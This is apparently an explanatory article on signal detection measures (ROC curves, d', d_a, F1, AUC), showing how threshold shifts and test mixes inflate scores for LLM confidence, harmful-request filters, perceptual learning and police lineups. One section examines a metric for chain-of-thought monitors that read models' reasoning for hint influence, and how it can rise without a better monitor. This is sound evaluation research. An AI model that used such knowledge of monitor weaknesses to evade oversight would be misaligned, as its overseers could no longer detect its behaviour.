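Hughes and colleagues compare the cautious and the eager forecast with the middling one, but the graph doesn't show which is better in either comparison. This may be because the forecasts differ only in their thresholds. All three values in the last column, calculated from their rates with the usual formula, are close to 2, so one detector with three thresholds could have produced the whole table.

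The choice between the two forecasts still matters to a farmer. Where 5% of crops need protection, switching from the middling forecast to the cautious one raises precision from 22% to 67% and lowers the share of "no treatment" forecasts that are correct from 99% to 97%.

### Bell curves of different widths

Using d' as the tie-breaker means assuming that the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, known as the equal-variance assumption. For the detector that went from 70% and 10% to 80% and 15%, d' rises from 1.81 to 1.88 and c falls from 0.38 to 0.10. This looks like a lower threshold combined with a small improvement in discrimination, but that conclusion depends on the equal-variance assumption.

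To see why, plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) instead of plotting the rates themselves. If both groups of scores follow bell curves, of whatever widths, the ROC curve becomes a straight line:

z(hit rate) = a + s × z(false-alarm rate)

Here a is the value of z(hit rate) where z(false-alarm rate) is zero, and the slope s is the standard deviation of the negatives' scores divided by that of the positives' scores. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation of the negatives' scores raises z(false-alarm rate) by 1. The same step equals s standard deviations of the positives' scores, so it raises z(hit rate) by s.

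If the two score distributions have equal widths, the slope s is 1, and lowering the threshold raises both z values by the same amount, so d' stays constant along the curve. If s is above 1, the positives' scores are more tightly bunched than the negatives', and lowering the threshold raises d' without any change in the detector. If s is below 1, lowering the threshold reduces d'.

In the example, z(false-alarm rate) goes from −1.28 to −1.04, a rise of about 0.245. If the old detector's slope is 1.3, lowering its threshold to match would raise z(hit rate) by 0.32, from 0.52 to 0.84, which corresponds to a hit rate of 80%. The old curve then passes through the new point, and nothing has improved. Other slopes lead to other conclusions:

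| Slope of the old detector | Its hit rate at 15% false alarms | The new version, at 80%, is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 76.4% | 3.6 points better |
| 1.0 | 77.9% | 2.1 points better |
| 1.3 | 80.0% | The same |
| 1.5 | 81.4% | 1.4 points worse |

An index called d_a allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

The measure d_a divides the distance between the two averages by the square root of the mean of the two squared standard deviations. When the slope s is 1, d_a equals d'. With a slope of 1.3, the square root is 0.862 and the bracket is 2.19 for both versions, so d_a is 1.89 before and after. It can also be converted into the area under the curve, which is 0.91 in both cases.

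The slope, s, has to multiply the false-alarm term. The formula printed in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) multiplies the hit term by s instead. Using that version here would show a rise from 1.69 to 1.84 even though nothing had changed.

Unlike d', d_a requires more than one operating point, because a single point doesn't determine a slope. An outsider also can't get the slope by drawing a line through the old and new points, because that assumes both lie on the same curve, which is what needs to be determined.

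### Slopes measured in language models

A slope of 1.3 is plausible. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured slopes for four open-weight language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions at each of seven settings, for 224,000 answers in total. A positive here is a correct answer. The score is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer, which measures its confidence.

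| Model | Slope on TriviaQA | Slope on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 1.18 | 1.30 |

The slopes differ between models and between question sets, though the models rank in the same order on both sets. If the detector in the example had Mistral's TriviaQA slope, going from 70% and 10% to 80% and 15% would be a gain of nearly four points, but with the base model's Natural Questions slope it would be no gain. These slopes are for confidence in factual answers, so they can't be used as the slopes of a filter that refuses harmful requests, but they do make equal variance a poor default.

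The estimated slope can depend on the method used. *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the earlier paper, covers three of the same models and reports slopes below 1 in every condition, some as low as 0.52. Human recognition memory typically gives about 0.80. For the base model on TriviaQA, Cacioli got 0.78 from a straight line through the plotted points but 1.17 from fitting two bell curves to the same data, so the two methods give opposite answers about which group of scores is wider. The later paper, which grouped the scores differently, reports 1.18.

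Labeling errors can also change the estimated slope. The program that graded the answers had marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, mainly when the right answer was inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral's slope on Natural Questions rose from 0.64 to 0.87, while the base model's slope on TriviaQA hardly changed. Cacioli considers the corrected values better but not final, because the new grading still rejects some correct answers. The example's rise of 0.07 in d' is too small to interpret without a good estimate of the slope.

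### Practice that raises false alarms

Psychologists who study perceptual learning have faced the same problem with human detectors. People practise a visual task for days, and the usual evidence of learning is that they can detect fainter patterns. In five experiments, observers looked for faint striped patches on a screen, and the contrast they needed fell with practice, as expected. But they also reported patches more and more often on trials that had none. These false alarms rose in all 27 observers for whom the researchers could count them, in some cases more than tenfold, from starting rates of a few percent.

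Most experiments of this kind can't reveal such a change because they show a patch on every trial and ask only where or when it appeared. Many researchers trust this design to keep response habits out of the results. The psychologists worked through a simple model of the task with four possible effects of practice: noticing more often that a patch is there, recognizing better which patch it is, becoming readier to report one, or favouring one of the possible answers. All four reduce the measured contrast and so look like learning, but they produce different patterns of error. For example, greater readiness to report produces more false alarms on empty trials, while better detection of real patches does not.

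In three of the experiments, observers made present-or-absent judgments about a patch only in the first and last sessions, and false alarms still rose, so practice at these judgments was not the cause. Observers also showed no growing preference for one interval over another. In the psychologists' model, fitted to one observer's data, the change came from better recognition and greater readiness to report, not from better detection.

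More false alarms don't prove that the observers deliberately became less cautious, and the researchers found several explanations that required no change of strategy. For example, suppose an observer's internal signal averages 0 on empty trials and 1.5 on trials with a faint patch, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the observer reports a patch when the signal is above 2. The observer then catches 30.9% of patches and has a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If practice amplifies every signal by a quarter and the observer keeps the cut-off at 2, hits rise to 46.0% and false alarms to 5.5%, while d' stays at 1.5.

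The same thing can happen to software. Retraining may stretch all of a filter's scores while the threshold setting stays the same. A threshold shift is a change in where the threshold lies relative to the scores, so leaving the setting alone doesn't rule one out.

### Recording scores instead of verdicts

Developers can avoid most of this guesswork by saving the score of every test case instead of only the verdict. They can then apply any threshold and compare the whole ROC curves of both versions.

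When the detector is a person, or a system that gives only answers, graded confidence can replace the score. Each level of confidence works as a separate threshold. Suppose the old detector in the example had rated cases as certain, probable, possible or unlikely positives, and its "flag" had meant "probable" or higher:

| Rating | Positives with this rating or higher | Negatives with this rating or higher |
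|---|---|---|
| Certain | 31.6% | 2% |
| Probable | 70.0% | 10% |
| Possible | 93.4% | 30% |

The three z values for positives are −0.48, 0.52 and 1.51, and those for negatives are −2.05, −1.28 and −0.52. The slope between each pair of neighbouring points is 1.3. The old detector could therefore have reached 80% hits at 15% false alarms, so the apparent gain disappears. With equal variance, the "certain" row would have shown about 40% of positives and the "possible" row 90%. Collecting such ratings costs more than collecting verdicts, but Bandos and colleagues point out that the likelihood ratios can sometimes show that one detector is inferior without them.

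Changing some other setting is a poor substitute for moving the threshold itself. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested whether temperature, which controls the randomness of a language model's answers, shifts the threshold without affecting discrimination. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, c moved, but the area under the curve also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and question set. The models also answered fewer questions correctly, with the base model's accuracy on TriviaQA falling from 59.2% to 33.6%.

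Temperature changes the answers, so each setting produces a different set of cases to judge. Prompting for caution didn't isolate the threshold either, since it moved c by at most 0.11 and also lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. Cacioli obtained these figures before correcting the marking program, so their exact sizes are uncertain. To trace a curve safely, a developer should store one fixed set of cases with their scores and vary only the threshold.

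## Which summary scores can rise without better discrimination?

Developers often combine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one number to rank versions or set a target. All the usual scores go up when a detector catches more positives and nothing else changes. Most can also go up when the threshold moves or the test contains a different mix of cases, sometimes by much more than they would from a real improvement.

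The table shows five common scores for the running example, in which 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful (a base rate of 1%). Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Youden's J | Hit rate × specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 99.0% | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, threshold 2.5 | 98.7% | 33.4% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Original, threshold 1.5 | 93.1% | 9.5% | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
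| Original, threshold 1.0 | 84.1% | 5.1% | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Flags everything | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, threshold 1.5 | 93.2% | 11.3% | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The retrained filter does better on all five scores than the original filter does at a threshold of 1.5. But a developer could raise accuracy, precision and F1 much further without retraining, by raising the original filter's threshold to 2.5. Lowering it to 1.0 would raise the other two scores.

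### Accuracy, precision and F1

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right:

accuracy = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

When 1% of requests are harmful, the original filter at a threshold of 1.5 makes about 692 mistakes per 10,000 requests, 661 of them false alarms. Switching it off would leave only 100 mistakes, all of them missed harmful requests. The filter is most accurate at a threshold of about 3.3, where it is right 99.05% of the time but catches fewer than 10% of harmful requests.

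*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) cites a review of 517 papers on problems where one class is rare. Of these, 201 used accuracy, although all the researchers knew their classes were unbalanced. Brabec and Machlica also came across several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always predicting the more common class.

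Accuracy is a reasonable measure of usefulness if the test set has the same base rate as real use and false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Even then, accuracy may rise because of a better threshold, without better discrimination.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

precision = base rate × hit rate / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Raising the original filter's threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 increases precision from 9.5% to 33%, but the hit rate falls from 69% to 31%. The remaining flags are more often correct because the filter no longer flags doubtful cases, including most of the harmful ones it caught before.

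Changing the mix of test cases can have an even larger effect. Researchers who study rare positives often keep every positive they have and discard most of the negatives. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the original filter at 1.5 has a precision of 91%. Brabec and Machlica give a correction:

adjusted precision = a × hits / (a × hits + b × false alarms)

Here a is the real base rate divided by the test's base rate, and b is the real share of negatives divided by the test's share of negatives. If the real base rate is 1% and the test is split evenly between positives and negatives, a is 0.02 and b is 1.98, which lowers the 91% to 9.5%. The correction assumes that the discarded negatives were chosen at random. If the test kept only the easy negatives, the correction can't account for the false alarms that the harder ones would have caused.

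Precision is safe for comparing two versions that have the same hit rate on the same cases. Higher precision then means fewer false alarms.

F1 combines precision with the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays closer to the lower one. Correct passes don't appear in the formula, so a detector can't get a good F1 by passing everything, as it can with accuracy. It can get a respectable one by flagging everything, though, if positives are common. When p is the base rate, flagging everything gives:

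F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

F1 can rise without better discrimination. On a test where half of the requests are harmful, a filter that flags every request has an F1 of 0.67. The original filter, with its threshold at 2.0, catches half of the harmful requests and flags only 2.3% of the harmless ones, yet its F1 on the same test is 0.66.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a detector with no information about its cases gets its highest expected F1 by flagging all of them, whatever the base rate. It also shows that a detector whose scores are accurate probabilities, so that 30% of the cases scored at 30% are positive, maximizes F1 by flagging every case whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. At a base rate of 1%, the original filter's best F1 is 0.32, so it should flag requests with at least a 16% chance of being harmful,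 which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.5. A weaker detector has a lower best F1, so tuning it for F1 lowers the probability at which it flags a case.

Under the same rule, whether a detector should flag a case depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues describe a case with a 10% chance of being positive. The detector should flag it if no other case has a higher probability, but not if many others are at 50%. Lipton and colleagues also examine the labelling of biomedical articles with 26,853 subject headings. They show that if a system has lost the clues it needs to recognize a rare heading, tuning it for F1 averaged across headings makes it assign that heading often.

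To compare two versions of a detector fairly by F1, developers should test both on the same cases, at the base rate of real use, and choose each version's threshold on other data. They should also report the F1 that comes from flagging every case alongside the detector's F1, because a value of 0.7 is excellent at a base rate of 1% but close to worthless at 50%.

### Scores that ignore the base rate

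Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the same score on a different scale:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + specificity) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

Flagging nothing, flagging everything and flagging at random all give a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Removing negatives at random doesn't change either score on average, but moving the threshold does. Lowering the original filter's threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 raises J from 0.62 to 0.68, because the hit rate rises by 15 points and the false alarm rate by only 9. Lowering it again to 0.5 brings J back to 0.62. J peaks when the threshold is halfway between the two groups of scores, so a developer who starts with a different threshold can raise J by moving it towards that point.

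Moving a detector's threshold to the point where Youden's J peaks is worthwhile only if the relative harm of misses and false alarms justifies it. At a base rate of 1%, maximizing J minimizes the harm from errors when one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. An evaluator comparing two detectors by J should use the peak value of each, with the thresholds chosen on separate data. A higher peak shows better discrimination at that operating point, although the ROC curves may still cross elsewhere.

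Some researchers multiply the hit rate by specificity instead of averaging them. The product is zero if the detector flags nothing or everything, and it is highest when both rates are high. Lowering the original filter's threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 raises the product from 0.65 to 0.71, just as it raises J. Unlike J, which is zero for random guessing, the product has a baseline of 0.25, the score of a detector that flags half of all cases at random (0.5 × 0.5).

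Easy negatives can inflate both scores. On the earlier test with easy harmless requests, specificity is almost 100% at both thresholds, so lowering the threshold raises the product from 0.69 to 0.84, nearly matching the 15-point gain in hits. The product is safe under the same conditions as J, provided that specificity on the test falls noticeably when the evaluator lowers the threshold.

### The curve behind each score

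A threshold shift changes these scores when the detector's ROC curve differs from the one the score implies. For example, J equals 0.5 at every point where the hit rate is the false-alarm rate plus 0.5, and these points form a straight line on the ROC plot. Using J to measure discrimination therefore assumes that a detector moves along such a line when its threshold changes.

Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, applied this method to ten scores. Each formula, rearranged to give the hit rate as a function of the false-alarm rate, yields the curve along which that score stays constant:

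| Score held constant | Implied ROC curve |
|---|---|
| J or balanced accuracy | Straight line with a slope of 1 |
| Accuracy | Straight line with a slope of (1 − base rate) / base rate |
| Precision | Straight line through the lower left corner |
| F1 | Straight line that becomes steeper as F1 rises |
| Hit rate × specificity | Curve that bends upwards |
| d' | Smooth arch from the lower left corner to the upper right |

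The same algebra gives the lines for precision and F1 and the curve for the product, though Swets didn't cover those scores. Eyewitness researchers call the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate the diagnosticity ratio. Points with the same ratio also lie on a straight line through the lower left corner.

Straight lines require an unusual detector. J stays constant only if the detector classifies some positives and some negatives with certainty and has no information about the rest, so that changing the threshold only changes how many of the rest it flags at random. The all-or-nothing detector in Azrieli's example works this way, and its J is 0.5 however many of the uncertain cases it flags. Most detectors instead give graded scores that reflect how likely each case is to be positive.

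*Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) collected measured ROC curves from many fields, including people spotting flashes of light or remembering odours, pigeons pecking at coloured lights, radiologists looking for brain lesions, weather forecasts and lie-detector tests. When Swets plotted z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate), nearly all the curves became close to straight lines, as they would if the scores in each class followed a bell curve. The slopes varied from about 0.5 to 1.5. He knew of no measured curves with the shape that J or accuracy implies.

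Along one curve at the edge of the range that Swets observed, J drops from about 0.8 to 0.4 as the false-alarm rate goes from 10% to 50%, even though the detector hasn't changed. The measure d' does better, but it still assumes a slope of 1. On another curve with a flatter slope that Swets considered, d' ranges from about 2.7 to 1.3. He recommended measuring several operating points and using the area under a curve fitted to them.

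### Why a larger test doesn't help

Psychologists have simulated experiments in which people discriminate equally well under two conditions but are more willing to say "yes" in one of them. Standard significance tests often showed a difference in the percentage of correct answers, which could be mistaken for a difference in discrimination. Adding people or trials made this error more likely.

Suppose a developer tests the original filter at a threshold of 1.5 and then at 1.0, using new requests each time, half of them harmful. Its accuracy is 81.2% at the first threshold and 84.1% at the second. With 500 requests at each threshold, a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect a difference a little over 20% of the time. With 5,000 at each, it would do so about 97% of the time. The larger sample makes the real change in accuracy easier to detect, but that change comes from moving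 the threshold and isn't evidence of better discrimination.

This mistake misdirected research on reasoning for about 30 years. People asked to judge whether arguments are valid wrongly accept around 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only about 10% of those with unbelievable ones. The gap between correct and incorrect acceptances is also wider for unbelievable conclusions, so psychologists concluded that people reason better about them. When researchers later collected confidence ratings, both conditions fitted a single curved ROC. People were more willing to accept believable conclusions, but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were believable.

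The same problem arises in reports of suspected child abuse, where the stakes are higher. These reports looked less accurate for Black children than for White children when measured by the percentage of correct decisions. A signal detection analysis found that readiness to report was substantially greater for Black children. For d', one type of data suggested that discrimination was better for Black children, while another suggested that it was slightly better for White children.

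Deciding between these measures requires knowing the shape of the ROC curve. Yes-or-no decisions don't provide it, even in a US national study that covered more than 1,500 agencies and nearly 12,000 detailed case reports. Smaller sets of graded judgements are more informative. Urgency ratings from real referrals in New Zealand produced curved ROCs, as did the ratings of 540 teachers who read a description of an eight-year-old boy and rated whether he was being abused or whether they should report the case. The teachers' curves bent strongly whether the description presented the boy as White, Black or Hispanic. Percent correct implies a straight ROC curve, so it is a poor measure of who judges these cases better.

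### Areas and fixed false-alarm rates

If a developer has saved the scores, three other measures are available, and moving the threshold doesn't affect any of them. The most common is AUC, which a developer can count directly from the scores:

AUC = pairs in which the positive scores higher / all pairs of one positive and one negative

AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs that the detector ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* points out that this share is also the quantity behind the Wilcoxon statistic, which tests whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Randomly dropping positives or negatives changes the base rate but leaves AUC the same on average. Stretching or shifting all the scores doesn't change AUC either, because only their order matters.

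Replacing hard negatives with easy ones raises AUC even when the filter is unchanged. The original filter ranks 92% of pairs correctly with the usual harmless requests and 99.8% with easy ones that score −2 on average. If easy requests replace half of the usual ones, its AUC is the average of these two figures, 0.96, which is also the retrained filter's AUC on the usual test. If 90% of the harmless requests were easy, the original filter's AUC would be 0.99.

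The same effect can make a detector look worse than it is. Swets analysed aptitude tests as predictors of success at four Navy schools and got AUCs from 0.66 to 0.72. He noted that these values were too low because the data covered only candidates the Navy had selected for the courses. With the weakest candidates missing, those who passed and those who failed were harder to tell apart.

AUC can also mislead when the test cases stay the same, because it includes operating points that nobody would use. The redesigned filter has an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.92 for the original, but their ROC curves cross, and the redesigned filter catches more harmful requests at low false-alarm rates. A company that could tolerate few false alarms would be wrong to go back to the original for its higher AUC.

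In network security, where attacks are rare and each alarm takes an analyst's time, Brabec and Machlica put the highest useful false-alarm rate at 0.01%, so 99.99% of the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is irrelevant. In their example, which has 1,000 negatives per positive, one curve has a 5% higher AUC than the other but is worse in the region that matters. AUC is safe for comparing two versions of a detector if both are tested on the same cases and their curves don't cross.

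Partial AUC addresses the problem of irrelevant operating points by measuring the area only up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Brabec and Machlica suggest this for anyone who has to report an area. Dividing by the width of the range turns it into an average:

scaled partial AUC = area from zero to the limit / limit = average hit rate over that range

At false-alarm rates up to 10%, the original filter's hit rate averages about 60% and the redesigned filter's about 73%, which reverses their ranking by full AUC. Replacing half of the harmless requests with easy ones still inflates this average, raising the original filter's to about 71%. When the curves cross, developers can also choose a false-alarm limit that favors their version, so they should set the limit before the test, based on how many false alarms users can accept.

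The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the simplest of the three measures:

hit rate at rate r = share of positives that score above the threshold at which a share r of negatives is flagged

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the original filter catches 37% of harmful requests and the retrained one catches 57%. Replacing half of the harmless requests with easy ones raises the original filter's catch rate to 48%. The easy requests almost never score high enough to cause a false alarm, so the filter can flag nearly 2% of the usual harmless requests and still have a false-alarm rate of 1% overall.

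A developer should state the target false-alarm rate in advance and set the threshold using harmless requests that aren't in the test. The false-alarm rate on the test will then differ slightly from the target, so the report should include both. If the developer also tests each version of the detector on the same requests, with enough borderline ones, the detection rate at that threshold is the best single number for a buyer who will operate at the target false-alarm rate.

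### A combined score for monitoring a model's reasoning

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) introduced a version of the product score for a new kind of detector, a model that monitors another model's reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the monitor can read this text for signs of bad behaviour. In one type of test, researchers ask the same question many times, with and without a hint that suggests a particular answer. The monitor must then decide from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer.

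A positive in this test is an answer caused by the hint. Researchers can't identify the positives individually, because the model sometimes gives the hinted answer without seeing the hint. They can only estimate how many there must be. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, restate OpenAI's formula, which in words is:

minimum share caused by the hint = (hinted answers with the hint − hinted answers without it) / hinted answers with the hint

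credited hit rate = share of hinted answers that the monitor flags / minimum share caused by the hint, up to a maximum of 1

score = credited hit rate × √(specificity with the hint × specificity without it)

The first line uses the percentage of runs that end in the hinted answer. The credited hit rate uses only runs that had the hint and ended in that answer. For specificity with the hint, the negatives are runs where the model saw the hint but gave another answer.

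The specificity terms prevent a monitor from succeeding by flagging everything. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that these terms are separate so that a monitor can't do well by avoiding false alarms only when there is no hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses only the credited hit rate as its score. A monitor that flagged every response would get a perfect 1 on that score but 0 on OpenAI's.

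Like any product of this kind, OpenAI's score can still rise through a threshold shift. The risk is greatest when specificity barely varies. *Value Leakage* (2026) used the score to study whether models' reasoning reveals biases that affect their answers. In one of its tests, both specificities were at or near 1 for every model, so differences in the score came mostly from the credited hit rate. Unless some of the negatives are close to the monitor's threshold, a monitor that flags more readily could raise its score in such a test with almost no visible drop in specificity.

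The credited hit rate can also rise because the model changed, even if the monitor flags the same share of hinted answers. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it. At least 60% of the hinted answers in runs with the hint must then be due to it, since (50 − 20) / 50 = 0.6. If the monitor flags half of them, its credited hit rate is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Now suppose a new version of the model follows the hint less often and gives the hinted answer in only 40% of runs with it. The minimum share due to the hint falls to 50%. If the monitor still flags half of the hinted answers, its credited hit rate rises to a perfect 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

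The formula assumes that as many of the monitor's flags as possible fell on answers the hint had caused. Fu and colleagues prove that the credited hit rate is therefore only an upper limit on the true one, and they derive the lower limit by assuming the opposite:

lower limit = (share flagged + minimum share caused by the hint − 1) / minimum share caused by the hint, or 0 if this is negative

In the example, the lower limit falls from 0.17 to 0 while the credited hit rate rises from 0.83 to 1. The monitor's true hit rate could have risen or fallen.

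Fu and colleagues found a case of this when they trained models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. They used a simpler score, the credited hit rate multiplied by specificity with the hint, and calculated a second version using the lower limit instead of the credited hit rate. Both versions generally improved after training. But for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, one training method raised the first version by 12.45 points and lowered the second by 6.22 points on a set of logic questions with hints.

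Dropping questions on which the hint has little effect reduces the problem, because a small minimum share makes full credit easy to get. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* selects questions using 60% of the runs and calculates the score from the rest, so that the same lucky runs can't affect both steps. But a hint that sways one model may not sway another, so the two models may be scored on different questions. A better solution is to use hints that suggest an answer the model would never give without them. Every hinted answer is then due to the hint, and Fu and colleagues show that the upper and lower limits become equal.

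## Did new lineup procedures and misinformation games sharpen judgement or only add caution?

Psychologists have had two long arguments over whether a new method helps people tell two kinds of case apart or only changes how readily they say yes. One argument is about police lineups, and the other is about online games that teach people to recognize fake news. In both, researchers first judged the method by comparing how far two rates or ratings had fallen. Critics then drew ROC curves from the same kind of data and reached different conclusions.

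### The ratio that favoured sequential lineups

A police lineup mixes one suspect with several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. In the traditional simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the faces together. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one face at a time and says yes or no to each, and usually only the first yes counts.

To compare the two, researchers show people a staged crime and then a lineup. Some lineups contain the culprit, and in the others an innocent suspect replaces him. The hit rate is the share of culprit-present lineups from which witnesses pick the culprit. The false-alarm rate is the share of culprit-absent lineups from which they pick the innocent suspect. Choosing a filler counts as neither, because police know that fillers are innocent and would not charge them.

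Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) pooled 72 tests of the two methods, with 13,143 witnesses. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, take these averages from the published studies of adults with a complete design:

| Lineup | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 52% | 28% | 1.86 |
| Sequential | 44% | 15% | 2.93 |

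Steblay and colleagues agreed that sequential lineups may make witnesses more cautious, but they considered the method superior because its diagnosticity ratio, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, was higher. The argument has some appeal because switching to sequential lineups cuts false identifications by 46% and correct ones by only 15%. If half of all suspects were guilty, 65% of those picked from simultaneous lineups would be guilty, compared with 75% from sequential ones.

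The trouble is that caution alone raises the ratio. For the original request filter, it is 5.3 at a threshold of 1.0, 10.3 at 1.5 and about 22 at 2.0. Witnesses show the same pattern. Mickes and colleagues took data from an earlier experiment by Brewer and Wells, in which witnesses to a theft saw simultaneous lineups and rated their confidence, and counted only the identifications above a chosen level:

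| Identifications counted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% or more | 9.0% | 0.2% | 43.2 |
| 70% or more | 23.7% | 1.5% | 16.0 |
| 50% or more | 32.0% | 3.0% | 10.7 |
| 30% or more | 35.5% | 3.8% | 9.3 |
| All | 37.0% | 4.1% | 9.0 |

Every row describes the same witnesses looking at the same faces. The ratio is the slope of the line from the lower left corner of the ROC plot to the operating point. On a bowed curve, that line gets steeper as witnesses become more reluctant to choose, so the ratio tends to rise.

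Sequential lineups could still be better. Mickes and colleagues point out that, given only the two average operating points, the sequential point could lie on a higher curve, the same curve, or a lower one.

The usual formula for d' can't be used to tell whether sequential lineups sharpen judgement or only add caution, because it describes a yes-or-no decision about a single case, and a lineup witness chooses among several faces. Applied to the averages above, it gives 0.63 for simultaneous lineups and 0.89 for sequential ones, which seems to favour the sequential method. Palmer and Brewer (2012) fitted a signal detection model designed for lineups to earlier studies and found about the same d' for both methods, but witnesses were more cautious in sequential lineups. Mickes and colleagues considered this a step forward but objected that the model relied on barely tested assumptions, such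 as bell curves of equal width, and preferred to measure ROC curves.

### Three experiments with a stolen laptop

In all three experiments, people watched a short video of a man stealing a laptop from an empty office, solved some anagrams, and then saw a simultaneous or sequential lineup. Half of the lineups contained the thief. Anyone who picked a face also gave a confidence rating from 10 to 100, and each rating served as a separate threshold.

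The first experiment tested 598 students in a laboratory, with six faces in each lineup. The simultaneous curve was higher, and the difference in area under the two curves was statistically significant. At a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, witnesses picked the thief from 55% of simultaneous lineups and 33% of sequential ones. The second experiment repeated the procedure online with 631 people. The simultaneous curve was again higher, but chance could explain the gap.

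The third experiment tested 556 people online with deliberately unfair lineups, because earlier work had suggested that sequential lineups might help most when the lineup is unfair. The innocent suspect's photograph was the thief's own, with the hair, skin tone, nose and face shape altered. The curves for the simultaneous and sequential lineups were close together, with a slight, non-significant advantage for the simultaneous lineup.

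The online experiment with fair lineups also shows how the ratio can favour the worse method. Suppose that witnesses choose from a simultaneous lineup at any level of confidence, but from a sequential one only when they are at least 60% confident:

| Lineup and identifications counted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, all | 53.0% | 9.8% | 5.4 |
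| Sequential, 60% or more | 35.9% | 5.6% | 6.4 |
| Simultaneous, 70% or more | 43.2% | 5.7% | 7.6 |

Police who want fewer false identifications could keep the simultaneous lineup and disregard hesitant witnesses. The third row shows that this would give them nearly the same false-alarm rate as in the second row, with a hit rate seven points higher. Comparing only the first two rows would make the sequential lineup look better.

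When all identifications were counted, the ratio was higher for simultaneous lineups in the first two experiments (11.2 against 6.8, and 5.4 against 4.7) and equal in the third. These results are evidence against a sequential advantage, but they don't explain why Steblay and colleagues had found one. All three experiments also used the same video and the same thief.

### Does the curve measure the witness or the lineup?

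Supporters of the diagnosticity ratio objected that ROC curves were the wrong tool for lineups. Rotello and Chen (2016) described and answered these supporters' arguments in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*.

Gary Wells and colleagues argued that a witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup, while an ROC curve allows only two responses. Rotello and Chen replied that the diagnosticity ratio merges filler picks with rejections in the same way, so this can't be a reason to prefer the ratio.

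In a related objection, Wells and colleagues argued that fair lineups can lower the false-alarm rate without helping the witness's memory, an effect they called "filler siphoning." In a fair lineup, a witness who picks the wrong person will often pick a filler, which does the suspect no harm. In a biased lineup, where only the suspect resembles the culprit, most witnesses who make a mistake pick the suspect. Wells and colleagues supported the argument with data from another team's experiment. Fair lineups had the higher ROC curve when only choices of the suspect counted as false alarms, but biased lineups had the higher one when choices of fillers counted too.

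Rotello and Chen attributed the reversal to the fillers. In the biased lineups, some fillers looked nothing like the culprit, so witnesses could easily tell the culprit from the average face in a culprit-absent lineup. That ability doesn't help police, because they already know the fillers are innocent. They need to know how well a method separates guilty suspects from innocent ones, and the fair lineup did this better.

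James Lampinen used a simulation to argue that ROC curves don't measure discrimination. He gave simulated witnesses equally good memories and showed them either a single photograph or a lineup of six, and the single photograph produced the higher curve. Rotello and Chen repeated the simulation over a wider range of thresholds. The two curves were indistinguishable by eye at false-alarm rates up to about 10%, where the most confident identifications lie. The areas under them typically differed only in the fourth decimal place, while raising d' by one unit added about 0.02 to the area.

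Their model also shows how the same memory can look in different lineups. Suppose innocent faces have an average familiarity of 0 and the culprit's face 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the witness picks a face only if its familiarity is above 1.0. A witness who sees six photographs together picks the most familiar face above that threshold, while one who sees them one at a time picks the first face above it.

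| Procedure | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 69% | 15.9% |
| Six together | 56% | 10.8% |
| Six in sequence, first yes counts | 47% | 10.8% |

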